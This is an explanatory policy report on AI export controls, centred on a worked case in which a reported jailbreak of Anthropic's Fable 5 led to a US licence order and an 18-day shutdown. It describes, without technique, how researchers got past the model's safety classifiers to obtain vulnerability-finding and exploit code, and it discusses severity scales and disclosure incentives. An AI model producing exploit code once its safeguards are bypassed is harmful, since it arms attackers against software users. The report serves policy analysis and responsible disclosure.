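Under China's existing rules, many companies that offer generative AI to the public must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice this works much like permission to release, although it has mainly addressed content rather than biological or cyber risks. Özcan and colleagues say the rules cover open and closed models alike.

The draft of October 2026 would add a true export licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the licence would cover the weights, source code and architecture of any model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it would be covered. Installing such a model on foreign infrastructure would require a licence, but using it through an API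 or an app would not. A separate ban covers certain tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

The draft is much looser for open weights than it first appears. It exempts technology already in the public domain, which seems to cover K3, and officials plan simplified procedures for open-source exports. The state-run Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* describes these procedures as "immediate approval upon filing". If officials approve every application immediately, the licence becomes little more than a register. Officials would still learn who was publishing what, and they could presumably tighten the procedure later without a new law.

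The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. According to Akin, it is not yet settled exactly which activities they must register.

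## A worked case: the June 2026 export licence for two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials acted after another company reported a jailbreak. Anthropic responded to the requirement by switching both models off for everyone. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the licence requirement the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

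### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

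Anthropic's relations with the government were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over military use of Claude, after which the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk". It also cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that officials had approved. Officials suspected one of the 50, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

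Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Fortune (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable at the White House's request.

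The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, according to Herrera and Nolan. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it he required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline, while its other models stayed available.

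### A licence requirement imposed by letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

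The order covered foreigners inside the US under the concept of a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China.

It is much less clear that using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the regulations exclude compiled programs from deemed exports even though engineers can, with effort, work back from them to the source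 code.

The letter also covered more people than the rule it cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face. Weights fit export law best, but a control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, such as those containing the information needed to build a hacking tool. That could justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters were failing to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. He added that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered online software. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law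 & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the requirement.

### Precaution or overreaction

Most of the government's side of the story comes from David Sacks, whose posts Rozenshtein summarises, and from an unnamed official who spoke to Axios, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays. The two sides disagree about what happened as well as what it meant:

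| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials ask for a voluntary fix first? | Yes. Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model | A source familiar with the company says the demand on 12 June was the first sign of concern |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It made a "cyber weapon" operable, according to Sacks | It was narrow and gave access to routine defensive work |
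| What evidence did Anthropic receive? | No detailed public account | Only verbal evidence from the government by the evening of the order |
| How long should the model stay off? | Until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take weeks, according to the official | It should not have gone off at all |

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless explains the case for the order, which is that officials should stop the deemed export first and judge the technical merits afterwards. They could restore access later, but they could not undo whatever an attacker had already learned from the model.

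The case against the order is that Fable posed little marginal risk. Anthropic reported that several weaker models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had. In one instance Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. If this is right, attackers could get almost everything the order denied them from other models.

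Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its later account described a more serious finding than its first. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the night of the order, mentions a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about. The exploit code appears only in the post of 30 June. Anthropic has since listed exploit development among the activities that Fable's classifiers should block, so "routine" understates that part of the finding. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but no outsider has published a test of how well it works on harder targets.

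Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why the two sides talked past each other. A government can restrict a model because the model adds to what adversaries can already do, or simply because it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison is irrelevant under the second approach, which is also much easier to administer because officials don't have to track what every other model can do. But that approach could cover nearly every frontier model.

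A jailbreak of Fable doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose users were vetted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass. Official concern about who those partners were would explain it better. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

Some observers suspected that the order was revenge on Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as vindicating the Pentagon's break with the company. But hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later officials also limited the launch of a model from OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them.

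The government has not published the evidence that would settle these questions. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released. They asked who had tested the models, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the flaw, and what would end the restriction. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm Amazon's role, and said that other departments had not reviewed the department's letter because the law didn't require it.

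A short pause to check Amazon's report was defensible given what officials knew on 12 June. An 18-day pause is harder to defend if Anthropic's comparison is right, because government testers could have run the same prompts on other models within a few days.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". The letter mentioned "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

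The department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access from 1 July. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", and to report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). In public, Lutnick described the process as working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help. Officials therefore kept a role in later releases after the licence requirement ended, but no published rule sets out what happens if they object to one.

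The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Fable's blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the fix may have changed little about what a user could learn.

Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and a jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

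- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers could find out about it

A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. The Amazon finding would probably rate 0 or close to it, based on Anthropic's account. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable.

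The scale's baseline moves as other tools improve. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates 0 today because every scanner detects it. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which report to handle first, but it can hide a rise in total risk, as it can with model releases.

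CNAS proposes similar criteria and would have the government apply them. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and match the response to its severity. Responses would range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected them to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners.

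The limited launch began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, whereas Sam Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary review that President Trump had set up on 2 June.

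Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI itself decides which customers may use its less restricted security models, so his objection is to the government making that choice. A company that OpenAI turns away can try Anthropic or download an open-weight model, whereas the government could shut it out of every leading American model. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' concern that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials discriminate between companies.

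### What the next finder and the next developer learn

Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure recommends. But Anthropic had at most three days from Fable's launch, instead of the usual 90, before the government ordered access cut off.

A researcher who wants a flaw fixed might conclude that she should tell the government, since Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks, but one who depends on the model for her work might keep quiet for fear of losing it. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that staff there joked that the company had "snitched". A competitor could conclude, more cynically, that a well-placed report can take a rival's product off the market. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to want that, but other companies that sell models might. CNAS's proposal to test each reported jailbreak across the industry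 would discourage reports made for that purpose, because the competitor's own model would be tested too.

Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, since nobody knows how to prevent all of them. If people reported one narrow jailbreak a month and each led to an 18-day shutdown, the model would be offline for 216 days a year. A developer that risks a penalty that large has good reason to test longer before release and to show officials its safeguards early. It also has reason to block more harmless requests and to discourage outsiders from looking for jailbreaks.

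Rasser argues that the government lacked any proportionate response between doing nothing and forcing a shutdown. The eventual repair suggests one such response, in which officials would have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while it trained a narrower filter. Users who wanted help with an essay or a spreadsheet would have noticed no change, and the partners using Mythos 5 to find and patch vulnerabilities would have kept their access.

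### If the weights had been public

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, nobody would have needed Amazon's technique to get past the safeguards. When Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, people in many countries would already have had copies that neither the order nor the new classifier could affect. The government could not have kept the model locked down until it had strengthened its own systems, as the official planned.

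Export law would also have been weaker against an open-weight release. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication, and the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. The government therefore has less legal power over releases that nobody can reverse than over those the developer can.

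Open weights would have let defenders keep their tool whatever officials decided. Outsiders could also have tested whether Fable did anything that GPT-5.5 could not, instead of having to take either Anthropic's or Sacks's word for it.

Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers abroad so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. If many follow that advice, the order will have moved users towards models that no similar order can withdraw. One such model, Kimi K2.7, could already do the task that Amazon's researchers demonstrated, according to Anthropic's tests, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it throughout the 18 days.
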